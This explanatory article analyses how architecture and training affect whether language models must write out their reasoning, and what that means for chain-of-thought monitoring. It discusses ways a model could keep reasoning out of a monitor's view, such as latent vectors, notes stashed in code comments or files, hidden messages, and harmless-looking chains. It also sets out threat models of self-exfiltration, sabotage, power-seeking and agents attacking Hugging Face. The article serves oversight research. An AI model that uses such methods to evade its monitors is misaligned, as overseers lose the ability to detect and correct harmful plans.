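| Recurrent blocks | a state that moves from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer whose layers run k times per token | the vectors after each repetition | k L (log T + log D) |
| Hidden vectors instead of C written tokens | the final vector of each pass | C L (log T + log D) |
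| Memory that stores activations between conversations | the stored activations | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

With recurrent blocks, the longest path can go up through the layers or from token to token along the text. For a model with 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and 32,768 tokens, the formula for standard transformers gives 676, and the formula for recurrent blocks gives about 361,000.

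For some recurrent networks this is a large overestimate. Mamba's update rule doesn't depend on its current state, so a circuit can combine updates in pairs before it has the starting state, as in the doubling methods for automata. For this reason, Redwood Research counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, and the same goes for the recurrent layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A recurrent block whose update depends on the state in a more complicated way may have no such shortcut.

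### Hidden vectors instead of words

Unwritten computation deepens most when vectors replace written tokens. In COCONUT, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a word. A thousand such steps multiply the depth of one pass by a thousand. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth bound of 4,490 per pass, so it would need only three of these steps (3 × 4,490 = 13,470) to exceed the bound of the 27-billion-parameter model.

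Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that this method is appealing because the model no longer has to compress its intermediate result into words before it can continue. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The model's vector of 1,152 16-bit numbers has 18,432 bits, or 1,024 times as many.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether people could read such vectors. People might be able to if training made the vectors resemble ordinary word vectors, but not if training only rewarded their usefulness for solving problems. The two definitions give different results for a milder version, in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of several words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count it as readable because the mixture consists of ordinary tokens, while Redwood Research counts it as opaque because the model never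 received such mixtures in its initial training.

### Looped transformers

Looping means running some layers several times before each token. It doesn't have to make a transformer deeper. In Redwood Research's example, a 120-layer model becomes a 60-layer block run twice, which has the same depth but fewer parameters. Developers can then add repetitions without adding parameters, and some designs let the number of repetitions vary from token to token. With a fixed number of repetitions, the network stays within TC0, like any transformer with a fixed number of layers. It goes beyond TC0 only if the number of repetitions grows with the input.

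The design became controversial in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI used it in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, says that part of the model uses it, whereas Raschka treats the architecture as rumour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning, and he and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep that reasoning legible. According to Redwood Research, he also said the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

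This is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Redwood Research thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the growth rate Redwood estimates for open models, depth would take three to four years to double. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

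### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and revises many positions at once over several passes. If only text carries over from one pass to the next, every draft is readable, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however many passes the model makes.

Readable drafts can still reveal little about the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft containing "The answer is 8" followed by one containing "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its best guess, but not why.

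Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma passes hidden vectors along with the text, so Redwood Research assigns it a high depth. According to Redwood Research, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that they can often work out what these vectors encode. If so, the vectors might count as readable under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question-answering test. Redwood Research doubts that such analysis can replace written reasoning and expects it to work less well on larger models.

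More passes also don't guarantee more serial reasoning. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025) studies models that turn random noise into an answer using a *score network*, which estimates the direction in which a noisy vector becomes more probable. If a constant-depth network calculates these directions exactly, the diffusion model can only solve next-token problems in TC0. The number of passes it needs to get close to its final distribution doesn't grow with the prompt, so further passes hardly change the answer. If the network doesn't have to match a real distribution, the process can simulate any Turing machine.

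Trained models fall between these extremes, and Liu only conjectures that a good but imperfect network has the same limit. Sudoku experiments that Liu cites are consistent with this conjecture. Filling in all the digits at once worked on easy puzzles but failed on hard ones, and filling in one digit at a time worked best.

### The argument that hard reasoning must appear in the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, used the depth limit to argue for overseeing AI systems with an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of harmful intent. The monitor would be reliable if the model couldn't plan anything harmful without writing the plan down.

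Their argument has four steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require advanced planning and reasoning.
2. Such reasoning needs a working memory, where the model stores intermediate results and builds on them.
3. In a transformer, results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through written tokens. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.
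4. Models learn to write from human text, so people can by default understand what they write.

The third step follows from the architecture, and filler tokens don't change this because they add width but not depth. But any token that the model chooses itself can serve as working memory. A model could keep its intermediate results in a code comment or in a file that it reads back later, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss them.

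### Are hard tasks serial?

The argument holds only if harmful tasks require many dependent steps, which isn't the same as being difficult for people. Recognising a rare disease from a list of symptoms is hard for most people, but a model that has learned the pattern may need few dependent steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning under uncertainty as a task that probably has no shallow exact solution, but heuristics can still work well.

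Redwood Research replies that a model can consider many strategies in parallel but probably has to develop and revise any one of them step by step. Its examples of such tasks are starting an unauthorised copy of the model inside a company and plotting to gain power. Korbak and colleagues also think a model would probably need serial reasoning to copy itself out of its developer's control or sabotage work, because it would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. These judgements are plausible, but nobody has measured how many dependent steps any of these tasks needs.

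Korbak and colleagues also accept that some harmful acts need little reasoning. If a company lets an agent approve payments, approving a fraudulent one takes a single decision, which the model can make within one forward pass. As people give AI systems more authority, more harmful acts will need little reasoning.

### Is the depth small enough to matter?

Gemma 3 1B can perform up to 45 million sequential steps while writing a 10,000-token chain of thought, compared with 4,490 in one forward pass. A task that required 1% of those 45 million steps in sequence would need about 100 times as many as one pass allows.

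But we don't know which tasks need that many steps, because a chain of thought may spell out steps that a model could do in parallel or skip. The bound on depth can't settle this, since it's compatible with very long pointer chains. The best evidence that depth matters today is that models do poorly when they answer directly, but the star-graph experiments showed that part of this shortfall comes from training.

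This weakens the argument considerably. A developer could train a model to do several written steps in one pass without changing its architecture, and neither measure of depth would rise. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this concern. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain, but so does lower *perplexity* in the base model, meaning that it predicts ordinary text better before any further training. This is consistent with what Pachocki had said in September, that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

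Defenders of the argument can reply that it concerns the limit set by a model's layers, not how close current models come to it. Better training can bring a model closer to that limit but not past it, and the number of layers grows slowly. This reply works for tasks that are far too long for one pass. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that fewer tasks of moderate length will need written reasoning as models learn to do more in their activations.

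### Does the text carry the reasoning in readable form?

Even if a model has to write something down, the text may not mean what it seems to. Korbak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Training could also change the language, because reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers whether or not people can follow the reasoning. Earlier experiments of this kind made models drift away from normal English.

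Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing a chain of thought for hidden meanings by replacing it with a paraphrase that means the same to a person, then checking whether the model still reaches the right answer. If it does, the model was probably using only what people can read. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar wording can confuse a model for harmless reasons, so they recommend some light training on paraphrased text first. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checks that are easier to run, in which a language model scores a chain for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it contains.

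A model could in principle hide a message in text so well that no reader would detect it, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models that needed written reasoning struggled to hide it from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over how they write their reasoning.

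That evidence was soon out of date. By September, Redwood Research described the control of current frontier models as reasonably strong, citing OpenAI's report on Astra. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable, but describes its measures as imperfect proxies. In some of the tests, models with more control weren't better at evading monitors, according to a summary of the study in the business publication Inc. Russia.

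### Which tasks the argument covers

The argument is strongest when the required steps far exceed the model's depth and no short description can combine them.

| Task | Must a standard transformer write out its reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Running an arbitrary program for many thousands of steps | yes, unless the program has a shortcut |
| Developing and revising a long plan | probably, if the plan depends on many earlier results |
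| Following a long chain of pointers | not necessarily, because doubling needs few layers |
| Recognising a pattern, counting or recalling a fact | no |
| A harmful act that takes one or two decisions | no |

For tasks that a model can do in its activations (the lower rows of the table), a monitor depends on what Korbak and colleagues call the *propensity* to reason aloud. Models often write down their intentions when they don't need to, including phrases such as "Let's hack". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But training can weaken this propensity without any change in depth, so for these tasks a harmless-looking chain of thought is only weak evidence that the model has no harmful plan.
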